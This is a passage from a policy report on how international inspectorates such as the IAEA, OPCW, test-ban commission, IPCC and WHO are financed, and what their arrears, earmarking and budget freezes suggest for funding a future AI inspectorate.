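Confidentiality makes checking more expensive. Companies would object if inspectors shared trade secrets with a board that includes rival governments, so most delegates would probably see only summaries. An auditor would need security clearance and access to records that the companies want to protect. Suppose this raises the price of the audit from $3 million to $5 million and cuts the chance of finding the $10 million of waste to one half. The expected saving is then $5 million, the same as the cost. Members that skip this audit would not be free riding,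 because the group as a whole would expect no net gain from it.

Errors in an inspection are also harder to find than errors in accounts. If an official overpays a contractor, the invoice remains on file, but an inspector who misses a hidden training run writes the same report as one who inspects a developer with nothing to hide. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that some developer hides a dangerous training run. There is then a 60 percent chance that nobody hides one over ten years. In that case, an inspectorate that could not detect anything would have the same record as a perfect one, and members who judged it by its record would have no reason to intervene. If a developer did hide a run, members might learn of the failure only from a leak, an intelligence service or an accident.

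## How have states financed arms-control inspectors?

The closest precedents for an AI inspectorate are the IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the commission preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The commission runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions. All three charge their members assessed contributions based on the United Nations scale, and the United States pays the most to each.

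| | IAEA | OPCW | Test-ban commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | €439 million, of which €172 million is for inspections | €83 million | Roughly $130 million |
| American share | 25% | About 20% | About 22% |
| Main inspection work | Almost 3,000 verification activities a year | About 240 visits to chemical plants in a normal year, and the search for old weapons in Syria | More than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories |

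An inspection body may still carry out every inspection that governments allow, even when unpaid contributions leave it short of money. When an inspection does not happen, the cause may be a lack of money, or the inspectors may have had enough money and lacked only permission to enter.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Under Article XIV of the IAEA Statute, the Board of Governors divides the cost of inspections among all members. It uses a scale that the General Conference sets, following the principles the UN uses for its own budget. Under the agreements that most states have signed because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Agency and the inspected state each bear their own costs. The Agency therefore does not charge a country with many reactors for the extra inspections it needs.

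The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) shows how the Agency worked out each member's share for 2026:

1. It took each member's percentage on the UN scale for 2025.
2. It set the American rate at 25 percent instead of the UN's 22 percent, and left the 21 smallest contributors at 0.001 percent.
3. It multiplied every other member's percentage by 0.962, so that the total came to exactly 100.
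4. It applied these base rates to the budget, with an adjustment to the part that pays for inspections.

The country figures are in the Russian edition, the IAEA's *Шкала взносов государств-членов в регулярный бюджет на 2026 год* (2025). The United States owes about €110 million, China €84 million and Japan €29 million, which together is just over half of the budget. A member at the lowest rate owes a little over €4,000. (The Agency bills partly in dollars, and these sums count a dollar as a euro, as its budget does.)

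China's bill for the IAEA's regular budget rose by €20 million from 2025 to 2026. Its share was 14.7 percent in 2025, according to the IAEA's *Шкала взносов государств-членов в регулярный бюджет на 2025 год* (2024), and is 19.2 percent in 2026. IAEA members did not have to negotiate the increase, because the agency's scale of contributions follows the UN's. The total budget did not change, so China's larger payment reduced other members' bills and provided no additional money for inspectors.

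#### Shielding

The adjustment in the fourth step, called *shielding*, began in the 1970s, when IAEA members limited what poorer countries paid for inspections. Many of these countries had little or no nuclear industry and had joined mainly for help with medicine, farming and energy. The poorer countries still paid their full share of the other programmes, and richer members covered the shortfall for inspections.

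Members decided in 2003 to phase out shielding, and by 2026 very little of it was left. Only 41 of the poorest or formerly poorest members still benefit, paying 88 percent of their normal share of inspection costs. The discount totals about €71,000 out of €172 million. Vietnam receives almost half of the discount, and the United States pays about €28,000 more because of it.

Shielding is cheap now because the countries that still receive it have very small shares. The next group, which includes India, Indonesia, Turkey and China, lost its relief only in 2024. Giving that group a 12 percent discount would cost €5.5 million in 2026, about 77 times as much as the discount that remains.

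The IAEA sorted members into categories and gave each a fixed timetable, so a country that grew rich did not leave its category early. China therefore still had some protection from inspection costs long after it had become one of the UN's largest contributors. An AI inspectorate could offer poor members a similar discount at little cost, but it would be wise to tie the discount to current income.

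#### Budgets that barely grow

Two former Australian officials, John Carlson and John Tilemann, write in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* that a group of large Western contributors, known as the Geneva Group, has met since the 1960s to hold down the cost of UN organizations. In the 1980s the group began to insist on "zero real growth", meaning that budgets could rise only with inflation. This later became "zero nominal growth", under which budgets stay the same and inflation reduces what they can buy.

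Under the IAEA's 2025 and 2026 scales, members' assessments total €438,973,201 in each year, which is zero nominal growth. If prices rose by 2.5 percent between the two years, the Agency lost about €11 million of purchasing power. The part of the assessments for inspections fell slightly, from €172.8 million to €172.4 million.

The inspectors' workload has grown. Reactors keep producing spent fuel, which inspectors must account for long after use, and more countries have accepted inspections over the decades. Carlson and Tilemann also mention the difficult and expensive inspections in Iraq and Iran. Members have occasionally made an exception to near-zero budget growth. In 2003, after almost two decades of such growth, they approved a substantial real increase for inspections. They also agreed that year to end shielding.

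A flat budget does not prove that inspections became worse. The Agency replaced some visits with cameras and electronic seals, and it now inspects less often in countries where it has good evidence that nothing is hidden. Tight budgets may have encouraged some of these savings. But an inspectorate can make such savings only once, so it has to cut something else when its budget is next frozen.

#### Late payment

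Late payments have caused the Agency more immediate trouble than small budgets have. In September 2023, Director General Rafael Grossi said that members owed more than €200 million and that within a month he might be unable to pay salaries. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reported that 44 percent of members were in arrears and that he said the only comparable crisis had been in 1995.

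The next one came about two years later. In November 2025 the European Union noted a "serious liquidity situation" and pointed out that all its own members had paid, according to *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The accounts for 2025 showed €124.2 million in unpaid contributions, nearly a third of that year's assessment. In the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, the EU called the increase unprecedented.

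By June 2026, Grossi was warning that the IAEA could pay for its operations only until mid-August. The EU said in EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* that more than half of the members, including some of the largest, had not yet paid. Carlson and Tilemann blame the United States and China, and call their delays "bullying behaviour".

That explanation may be too simple for the United States. Since the early 1980s, it has usually paid international organizations late in the calendar year, from the national budget that begins in October. An organization whose budget year starts in January must therefore operate for nine months or more without its largest contribution. This delay causes a shortage every summer, even when the American government has no dispute with the inspectors, and it becomes dangerous when another large member also pays late.

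The IAEA's secretariat has proposed increasing its cash reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, about €37 million, which would cover one month of spending. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* records the EU's support. The United States and China together owe more than five months' worth of spending. The reserve would help when several small members pay late, but it could not replace either of the two largest payments for long.

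There is little evidence that these shortages have weakened inspections. Carlson and Tilemann write that financial uncertainty forces the Agency to reschedule some activities and drop others, but they do not give an inspection as an example. The Agency has a legal duty to inspect, so a director who needs to save money will probably cut training, equipment or development projects first. The damage would appear slowly, for instance as older cameras and fewer experienced staff.

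#### Iran

The inspections in Iran show how members paid for extra work they urgently wanted done. Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement with six world powers gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) many additional tasks, such as checking how many machines were enriching uranium. The Agency estimated that these tasks would cost about €9.2 million a year. Members paid for much of the work with voluntary contributions, especially at first, and later moved roughly half of the cost to the regular budget.

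Carlson and Tilemann see this as typical. Governments that insisted on a small regular budget would pay separately for a programme they considered vital. This method got the inspectors their money, and continued to do so after the United States left the agreement in 2018. The extra inspections ended because Iran decided in February 2021 to stop allowing them.

Access then worsened. In early June 2025, Grossi complained that Iran's failure to cooperate was preventing independent checks, according to UN News' *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog* (2025). Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month, and the inspectors had to leave the country. A year later they still could not verify what had become of Iran's enriched uranium, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Director General* (2026). Iran had not told the Agency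 what happened to the bombed sites or the material stored there, some of it enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade (Geo News, 2026).

Inspectors have kept visiting Iran's Russian-supplied power plant at Bushehr, and they are ready to return to the other sites. The EU says there is no technical obstacle to their return (EEAS). They need Iran's permission, rather than more money, to make the first visits to the bombed sites. Finding and measuring the missing uranium could then be very expensive, and an agency that had trouble paying for its operations beyond August might not be able to do it quickly.

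### The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, all members pay assessed contributions that fund the administration of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and its visits to chemical plants. A state that possesses chemical weapons must also pay to destroy them and, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise, for the inspectors who monitor their storage and confirm their destruction. The same rule applies to factories that made the weapons.

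Charging states that possess chemical weapons for inspections seems fair, since countries that never had such weapons should not have to pay for a problem others created. It also gives possessors a reason to destroy their weapons quickly, because the inspection bills stop when the weapons are gone. For most of the OPCW's history, this arrangement mainly affected the United States and Russia, which had declared by far the largest stockpiles.

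The weakness of this arrangement was that the OPCW paid its inspectors first and billed the possessor state afterwards. Its budget assumed the money would arrive within the year, but it often did not. In 2001, late reimbursements and unpaid contributions left the organization so short of cash that it made far fewer visits to chemical plants than planned. Money was clearly the limit in this case, because the inspectors had the right to make those visits and the plants were in countries that had accepted them.

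The shortage also reduced inspections outside the countries that paid late. When a state with chemical weapons was late paying for their inspection, the OPCW still had to monitor them because the destruction plants were running. It saved money by visiting fewer private factories in other countries.

The rule also depended on possessors being able to pay. When Syria joined the convention in 2013, it was in a civil war and said it could not afford to destroy its chemical weapons. Other governments paid through a trust fund, and several lent ships or equipment. They cared more about eliminating the weapons than enforcing the rule, and any state that other countries fear enough can expect similar help.

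Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in 2017, and the United States did so in 2023. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons now depends almost entirely on assessed contributions. Its budget is €83 million, up from roughly €75 million in 2010, but it has fallen considerably after inflation. Part of that reduction is reasonable, because inspectors no longer have to be at American and Russian destruction plants all year.

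#### The crisis of 2026

In November 2026 the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the year's budget was missing. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) attributed the shortfall largely to the United States. By October the United States had paid 20 percent of its €17 million contribution, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). That left about €13.6 million unpaid, roughly two-thirds of the €21 million gap.

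The OPCW had already used up its €8 million reserve, which was almost 10 percent of its budget. This is a bad sign for the IAEA's proposal, which calls for a slightly smaller share, one-twelfth. A reserve of that size cannot cover a member that owes 20 percent of the budget.

Dallafior announced that the organization would pause its operational activities in December and revise its plans for 2027. The pause would cover training and deployments to Syria, even though voluntary contributions pay for part of that work. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad reports in *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب* (2026) that Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 that month, but both earmarked the money for particular funds, such as the one for Syria.

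These gifts would have covered only about 8 percent of the gap even if they had not been earmarked. Earmarking also means that a donor can pay for an inspector's flight to Damascus while the organization cannot pay for the security, equipment and headquarters staff the trip requires. Earmarked money worked for Iran partly because the IAEA's regular budget covered the supporting costs.

The OPCW's penalty for non-payment takes effect as slowly as the IAEA's. A member loses its vote once its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. For the United States, that amount is around €34 million, so it could have paid nothing for 2026 and still kept its vote.

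#### Syria before and after 2024

The main limit on inspectors can change within one country, as it did in Syria. The OPCW confirmed by 2014 that Syria had destroyed the stockpile it declared. President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons, and inspectors could not find what he had hidden. A larger budget might have paid for more analysts, but the government decided where inspectors could go and what they could see.

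Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. In May 2026 the inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of hidden chemical munitions, according to the weapons expert Gregory Koblentz in Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. Syria began destroying them under OPCW supervision in August, and it has handed over more than 100,000 documents that may lead to other sites. In early October, Dallafior warned that a shortage of money could force the organization to cut its core activities, including its deployments to Syria.

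For ten years the OPCW could not search Syria properly because the government was lying to it. It then gained the access it needed and almost immediately ran short of money. The delay could matter because nobody knows where all the remaining weapons are, and other armed groups may be looking for them too. This is the clearest recent evidence that unpaid contributions can stop inspectors from doing work they could otherwise do.

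Members should not base an inspectorate's budget on what it can do in an ordinary year. Access often opens suddenly, after a war, a change of government or a diplomatic agreement. An inspectorate that has spent its reserve on salaries cannot use that access.

### The nuclear test-ban commission

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Eight of them have not, including the United States and China, which have signed it, and a ninth, Russia, has withdrawn its ratification.

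In 1996, the signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna so that a detection system would be ready when the treaty took effect. They agreed to fund the commission through assessed contributions, which they have paid for almost thirty years. They have spent about $1 billion on building the system.

The plan calls for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Some stations measure vibrations in the ground, others detect sound waves in the ocean or atmosphere, and others collect radioactive particles and gases. More than 300 of the 337 facilities are now operating. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, including the first in 2006, when much of it was unfinished.

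The commission pays to build and run most of the stations. For the secondary group of seismic stations, many of which already belonged to national research institutes, the host country pays most of the running costs. The treaty also lets a state that builds or improves a station at its own expense deduct the cost from its assessed contributions, up to half of its yearly payment. This option is useful for governments that find it easier to pay their own engineers than to send money abroad.

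American payments have varied with political support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the US Senate rejected in 1999. In 2001 the Bush administration said it would stop paying for preparations for on-site inspections but keep supporting the monitoring network. American payments fell behind later in the decade. The Obama administration paid more fully and added voluntary contributions. In 2017 Congress restricted funding largely to the monitoring network.

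The United States therefore supported the part that supplied it with data and was much less willing to pay for inspectors who might visit American territory. This is consistent with the idea that a state may value inspections of others while fearing inspections of itself. But opponents of the treaty also argued that the United States should not pay for a treaty it had rejected, which could explain the same pattern.

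The commission has built nearly all of its network despite these changes. Uneven payments probably delayed some stations but did not prevent the system from working. The commission has also trained inspectors and held large exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan, but it cannot carry out a real on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect, regardless of its funding.

Even the monitoring depends on host governments. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data. Their operators reported communication problems. The commission had money to run the stations, but the data still had to pass through Russia, which might have wanted to hide something.

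Remote monitoring of AI data centres would have the same weakness. If a device monitoring a cluster of chips stops transmitting, the inspectorate will need the right to send an inspector to check it, and the inspector must be able to get there soon.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In these three bodies, governments blocked the most important inspections more often than a lack of money did. Iran closed its sites, Assad hid his weapons, and the test-ban treaty never took effect. Lack of money was the bigger obstacle at the OPCW in 2001 and again in Syria in 2026, when inspectors had access but members did not pay. An AI inspectorate would need both access and money, but it would differ from these bodies in ways that affect its finances.

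**An AI inspectorate might have far fewer places to visit.** The IAEA is responsible for more than a thousand nuclear facilities and other locations, and the OPCW can inspect thousands of chemical plants. The AI inspectorate costed earlier would visit 60 data centres. Having so few sites makes visits affordable, but it also makes each government's cooperation more important. The IAEA can lose access to most of Iran and still do most of its work elsewhere. If 35 of the 60 data centres were in one country and that country refused entry, more than half of the visits would be impossible.

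Dangerous AI could run in many places even if there are few data centres. Uranium is heavy and radioactive, and a country needs large, visible plants to enrich it, but someone who steals a trained AI model can copy it and run it in an ordinary commercial data centre that no inspector visits.

**An AI inspectorate's costs could change faster than its budget.** Nuclear inspectors have measured uranium in much the same units for decades, and a reactor may run for forty years or more, but AI developers may replace their models every few months. If members froze the inspectorate's budget at $184 million and the computing needed to test models became 30 percent more expensive each year, the same programme, including overheads, would cost about $251 million after three years. The inspectorate could pay for less than three-quarters of it, even without inflation in anything else.

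Delays would also do more harm to an AI inspectorate's work than to a chemical weapons inspectorate's. Old chemical munitions are dangerous, but they will still be in the ground a few months later. An evaluation meant to precede a model's release is much less useful afterwards, and a secret training run may leave few traces once it has finished. If an AI inspectorate paused its work each December, developers would have a predictable month without inspections.

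Private companies own most advanced AI, so a government that agrees to inspections must also make its companies accept them. Chemical weapons stockpiles, by contrast, belonged to governments, which could admit inspectors themselves. The OPCW's visits to private chemical plants are therefore a better precedent for AI inspections than its work on weapons. They show that companies can tolerate foreign inspectors, although a chemical plant probably has less to lose from a short visit than an AI developer whose most valuable asset could fit on a few hard drives.

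Private ownership could make the OPCW's payment rule easier to apply. The AI inspectorate would spend about $122 million a year on visits and model testing, and another $62 million on general costs. Suppose one country is home to six of the ten developers and has to pay for their inspections, and each developer costs the same to inspect. The country would owe $73 million for the inspections plus 25 percent of the general costs, for a total of almost $89 million. If members instead shared all costs by an ordinary scale, its 25 percent share would be $46 million.

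A government might well object to paying nearly twice as much for inspections it did not want. But it could pass the direct costs on to its developers. Each would pay about $12 million, which is small compared with the price of a computing cluster.

The rule would still create the OPCW's old problem on a larger scale, because two-thirds of the inspectorate's budget would come from billing the states it inspects. A state that disliked the inspectors could slow them down by paying late. To prevent this, the founders would have to collect the money before inspections instead of afterwards.

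Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country could end its inspection bills by destroying its weapons, which was the convention's purpose. Bills for AI inspections would create a different incentive, because a government is unlikely to close its AI industry to end them. It could more easily reduce them by declaring fewer data centres, or by arguing that a new model is only a small update that does not need testing.

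## What happens to bodies that live on voluntary money?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for an international scientific panel on AI, cannot bill its members, as the IAEA and the OPCW can. Each of its 195 member governments decides every year whether to contribute. The UN's AI panel also depends partly on donations, so it could face the same difficulties.

### The climate panel's trust fund

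Donations to the IPCC go into a trust fund that mostly pays for travel. The fund brings in delegates and authors from developing countries at a budgeted CHF 4,000 a journey (a Swiss franc is worth somewhat more than a dollar). At the October 2025 session in Lima, it supported 78 of the 323 participants, including some staff and translators, according to the IPCC's *Report by the Secretariat* (2026).

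The fund's income has changed a great deal from year to year, as budget tables from the IPCC (2025) and a fundraising paper from the IPCC (2026) show:

| Year | Total income (CHF million) | From the United States | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2017 | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 2023 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | 3.8 | None by 30 June | Up to 3.8 |

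In 2017 the United States stopped contributing to the IPCC, and other donors nearly doubled their contributions. Part of the increase was pledges for later years, which the accounts record when a government makes them. In 2025 other donors did not make up for the lost US money, and total income was about what they alone had given in 2024. President Trump withdrew the United States from the IPCC in January 2026.

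The American departure explains only part of the shortage. Income had already fallen by CHF 3.5 million between 2023 and 2024, while the United States was still paying. Almost all of that drop came from the European Union, which gave CHF 3.1 million in 2023 and about CHF 40,000 in 2024.

Only 26 countries contributed to the IPCC's fund in 2024, and the United States, France and Norway supplied almost half of its income. China gave CHF 17,940, less than a third of what Bulgaria gave. China's assessed contribution to the IAEA is thousands of times larger, so its small gift to the IPCC has little to do with what it can afford. India is not listed as a cash donor in any year since the fund began in 1989.

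The IPCC also costs more than its trust fund pays. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme pay its two most senior officials, and a dozen governments support the offices that help its working groups. This support can also end. Under the 2026 budget plan, the trust fund pays CHF 300,000 for administrative services that the meteorological organization had been providing free.

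#### How close is the fund to running out?

The IPCC spent CHF 6.9 million in 2025, CHF 3.1 million more than it received, so its cash balance fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million. In March 2026, the head of the UN Environment Programme, Inger Andersen, warned governments that the fund would soon be empty if this continued, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), a reporting service on environmental talks.

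In June 2026 the IPCC's deputy secretary, Ermira Fida, said that only 19 percent of the year's approved budget had arrived, the Pacific news service PINA reported. Donors were still paying faster than in 2025, when the fund had received just 11 percent of that year's budget by the end of June. The shortfall also matters less because the IPCC tends to spend much less than it budgets. In 2025 it spent about two-thirds of its CHF 10.4 million budget.

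The secretariat's own projections are a better guide than either warning. They show what would happen if donors went on giving CHF 3.8 million a year:

| Spending plan for 2026–2029 | Total cost (CHF million) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, with the usual underspending | 32.9 | Fund empty by the end of 2028 |
| Many meetings online, less translation | 26.2 | CHF 3.7 million left at the end of 2029 |
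| All meetings online from 2027, no translation or printing of the main reports | 17.4 | CHF 12.5 million left at the end of 2029 |

Under the first plan, the IPCC could not finish its current set of reports. It would need at least CHF 5.8 million a year to complete them and keep CHF 5 million for an orderly closure. After the March session, its chair, Jim Skea, told Inside Climate News that he had no "existential angst" about money and that only some of the worst cases threatened the cycle. By October he was warning that contributions of CHF 3.5 million put the reports at risk, according to the Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*.

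The IPCC's balance at the start of 2026 was enough for about 20 months of normal spending, far longer than the reserves of the OPCW or the IAEA would last. A body that cannot predict its income needs a reserve of that size, but a large reserve also gives donors an excuse to delay paying.

The secretariat has saved a little money by freezing a vacant post, reducing staff travel, holding meetings back to back and finding sponsors for its pavilions at climate summits. The third plan would save much more, but mostly by ending the travel that the fund exists to pay for. Scientists attending remotely with a poor internet connection, or at three in the morning, would have less influence on the text.

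#### Is money delaying the reports?

The reports have no publication date, mainly for political reasons. Many governments want all three main volumes finished before the UN reviews progress on the Paris climate agreement in 2028. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Kenya and others want more time. They argue that scientists in poorer countries need it to take part properly, as Reuters reported in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). Governments have failed to agree at six sessions in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), and the disagreement began in 2024, before the United States left.

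The dispute then spread to the budget. In March 2026 Saudi Arabia warned that postponing the timetable could leave the budget unapproved, Carbon Brief reported. In October India, Iraq, Syria, Burkina Faso and Tunisia opposed discussing the budget until members had settled the timetable. The session ended without agreement on the timetable or the budget.

The IPCC therefore faced a shutdown at the end of December even though it had money. If it received CHF 3.5 million in 2026 and spent the planned CHF 8.8 million, it would still have more than CHF 9 million left. But it could not spend its money without a budget, and the panel makes decisions by consensus where possible, so governments that had given little or nothing could hold up money that others had already donated.

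IPCC members approved a budget for 2027 on 4 December, after three days of online talks, and put off the timetable until March. The IPCC announced it could continue work on all its planned reports. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called that account "misleading" because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Climate Home News, as relayed by the Ukrainian outlet UA.News, reported that members had deferred money for some of the meetings needed to prepare the main reports.

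The shortage may still make the political dispute harder to settle. If the trust fund could pay for more scientists from poor countries to attend meetings, governments that want a slower timetable would have a weaker case. Anjal Prakash, an author of the IPCC's report on cities, told Down To Earth that members must correct the imbalance between rich and poor countries "through real resources, not promises".

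### The World Health Organization's attempt to change course

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a scale of assessments that sets each member's mandatory contribution. These assessed contributions covered most of its budget until about 1990. Members then held them down for decades while voluntary contributions grew, and by 2020 assessed contributions supplied less than a fifth of WHO's funding.

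The COVID-19 pandemic persuaded governments that it was unwise for WHO to depend on voluntary money. In May 2022 they agreed to raise assessed contributions in steps until these equalled half of the 2022–23 core budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. Members must approve each increase when they adopt a two-year budget. In return for the increases, they expected WHO to improve its management.

Members approved the first two steps, a 20 percent increase in 2023 and another in 2025, which together raised assessed contributions from about $957 million to $1.38 billion per two-year period. The second increase is more impressive because the United States, the largest contributor, had already announced that it was leaving.

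The United States' withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. The country had given WHO roughly $1.3 billion in 2022–23, most of it voluntarily, and it left without paying about $260 million in assessed contributions for 2024 and 2025. WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and announced it would cut almost a quarter of its staff.

These cuts make the reform look more successful than it is. Assessed contributions of $1.38 billion are 33 percent of a $4.2 billion budget, but would have been only 26 percent of the $5.3 billion that WHO first planned. If nobody pays the former US share of 22 percent, about $1.07 billion remains, or about 26 percent of the smaller budget. Members have to decide on the next step in 2027, when many will also be cutting their foreign aid.

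The reform still makes WHO less vulnerable to losing a large voluntary donor. When such a donor leaves, WHO has to find others willing to give more. Assessed contributions come from nearly 200 countries, most of which will keep paying regardless of what one member does. But assessed contributions don't protect WHO against a large member that leaves without paying its final bills.

### How earmarking takes control away from the board

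A board can sometimes offset a donor's earmark, which qualifies Graham's argument that earmarking moves funding decisions from the members to individual donors. Suppose an AI inspectorate has $100 million, and its board wants to spend $60 million on testing models and $40 million on visiting data centres. If donors earmark $30 million of the total for testing, the board can add another $30 million for testing and spend the remaining $40 million on visits, just as it had planned.

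If donors earmark $75 million for testing, the board has only $25 million left. Even if it spends all of that on visits, it will be $15 million short of what it wanted to spend on them. Donors take control once they earmark more for an activity than the board would have spent on it. WHO is much closer to this situation, since voluntary contributions supply most of its budget and donors restrict most of them. A board also loses control if a donor insists that its gift be added to what the board was already spending.

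Raising the assessed share therefore does more than make income predictable. It gives the board enough money of its own to offset donors' choices.

Some restrictions cause trouble even when the sums are small. Curl notes that members may give money on condition that it does not help countries they have imposed sanctions on. The board would probably reject such a condition in a vote, but a donor can attach it without one. Earmarking also takes up staff time, because officials have to look for donors and keep them satisfied. It would be hard to measure the damage by comparing earmarked projects with others, because donors often earmark money for responses to wars and epidemics, where projects are more likely to fail anyway.

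#### Three rules to limit donors' influence

Curl summarizes rules that the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas has proposed for accepting voluntary contributions. The first requires each project to have a minimum number of donors. The IPCC's office in Malaysia, which supports its work on cutting emissions, would pass this test because Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States earmarked CHF 904,508 for it in the revised 2025 budget. No single government could easily treat the office as its own, and the office can survive the American departure more easily than if it had one sponsor. But a donor could get round the rule by persuading a few friendly governments to add token sums. A minimum contribution from each donor would make that more expensive.

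Daugirdas would also cap the share of a programme's budget that any one donor can provide. A cap has a price, as donations to the UN climate secretariat show. One of its funds received $37.0 million in the first eight months of 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026). Bloomberg Philanthropies, an American foundation, gave $12.05 million, or 33 percent. Suppose a rule had limited every donor to 25 percent of the fund:

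1. The other donors gave $24.9 million, which must make up at least 75 percent of the total.
2. The largest possible total is therefore $24.9 million ÷ 0.75, or $33.2 million.
3. Bloomberg could give a quarter of that, or $8.3 million.

The cap would have forced the secretariat to refuse $3.7 million, a tenth of its income. It would also make later losses worse, because each dollar another donor withdrew would lower Bloomberg's limit too, reducing the total by $1.33. A cap works best when assessed contributions can keep the programme going without the refused gift. A body with no assessed contributions may decide that it cannot afford a cap.

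The third rule is to define in advance which restrictions donors may set. In Curl's example, a donor might be allowed to reserve money for vaccines but not for coronavirus vaccines made in its own country. An AI inspectorate could accept money for "testing models" but refuse money for "testing Chinese models" or money that can't be used to inspect the donor's own companies. This rule would lose the least funding, since most donors could reword their gifts. It is also the most useful rule for an inspectorate, because whom it inspects matters more than which kinds of work it does.

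Governments may find limits on earmarking money for specific activities easier to support in general than in a particular case. In June 2026, members of the UN climate convention were discussing such limits. In related talks, the European Union suggested that a special trust fund could receive voluntary contributions for international carbon trading, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. A single-purpose fund is a form of earmarking, although members would at least create it together.

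### Did donors' money change WHO's decisions?

Donors influence what WHO works on. Its budget for 2018–19 included about $900 million for eradicating polio, a disease with very few remaining cases. This was almost as much as members' compulsory assessed contributions for those two years, so paying for the programme from those contributions would have left little for anything else. Governments, the Gates Foundation and the service club Rotary gave money for polio that they might not have given for other diseases. WHO's members had themselves voted for eradication in 1988, but the donors determined how much WHO spent on it.

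The more serious accusation, which Curl attributes to some observers, is that WHO was slow to declare COVID-19 an international emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree, and WHO did not declare the emergency until 30 January. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting.

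The financial explanation for the delay is weak. China gave WHO about $10 million in voluntary contributions in 2018–19, roughly 0.2 percent of the budget, while the United States gave more than $650 million. If WHO had been protecting its income, it would have had far more reason to please the American government. President Trump instead accused it of favouring China and suspended American funding in April 2020. WHO officials may have hoped for larger Chinese contributions later, but nobody has produced evidence that this affected the decision.

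WHO needed China's cooperation more than it needed money, because the COVID-19 outbreak was in Wuhan and only the Chinese government could give WHO patient data, virus samples and permission to visit. Recordings that the Associated Press obtained show WHO officials complaining in private that China was withholding information while WHO praised China in public. The officials seem to have believed that they would lose access if they criticized China. The International Atomic Energy Agency has the same difficulty with its inspections in Iran, and a larger share of funding from assessed contributions would not have solved the problem for either body.

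The United States supplied 45 percent of the income of the IPCC's trust fund in 2016, nothing in 2017 and about CHF 390,000 in 2018, a fifth of its 2016 contribution. In October 2018 the IPCC nevertheless published a report calling for rapid cuts in emissions, which the American government of the time did not want. The report's authors were unpaid volunteers and the money mostly paid for other people's air travel, so a donor had little hold over them, though one report does not prove that they were immune to pressure. An inspector whose salary comes from a single government's gift would be more exposed to pressure.

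This kind of influence is hard to detect because staff may avoid a subject without being told to. A researcher would have to find decisions that changed after a donor gave or withheld money and rule out other reasons for the change. The budget provides that evidence for the spending on polio. The timing of the emergency declaration fits several explanations, and the sums involved are evidence against the financial one.

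### The case for voluntary money

Voluntary contributions let willing states pay for work that others would not fund. IAEA members used them to fund the extra inspections in Iran, and in 2017 voluntary contributions kept the IPCC's income steady when its largest donor stopped paying. A group of governments that wanted faster testing of AI models could pay for it without persuading every member to pay more. An AI body that required assessed contributions from the start might also have far fewer members, or might never be created.

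Voluntary money can get a body round a blocked budget only if the body can spend it without every member's consent. The IPCC, for example, could not spend willing donors' money in 2027 until the other governments agreed. Founders who drop the need for unanimous consent give members less control over what donors pay for.

Donors can also discipline a body that performs badly by withholding voluntary money. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria depends on voluntary contributions. In January 2011, press reports drew attention to about $34 million of fraud that the fund's own inspector general had uncovered in some of its grants. Germany and Sweden suspended their payments. The fund commissioned an outside review, tightened its financial controls and changed its leadership within about a year.

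Any board would have found it hard to force such changes so quickly, but the two governments could act without anyone's permission. The fraud, however, involved a very small part of the roughly $13 billion that the fund had paid out by then. In November 2011 the fund cancelled its next round of grants because it was short of money, partly because of the financial crisis. Some of the harm therefore fell on patients who had nothing to do with the fraud.

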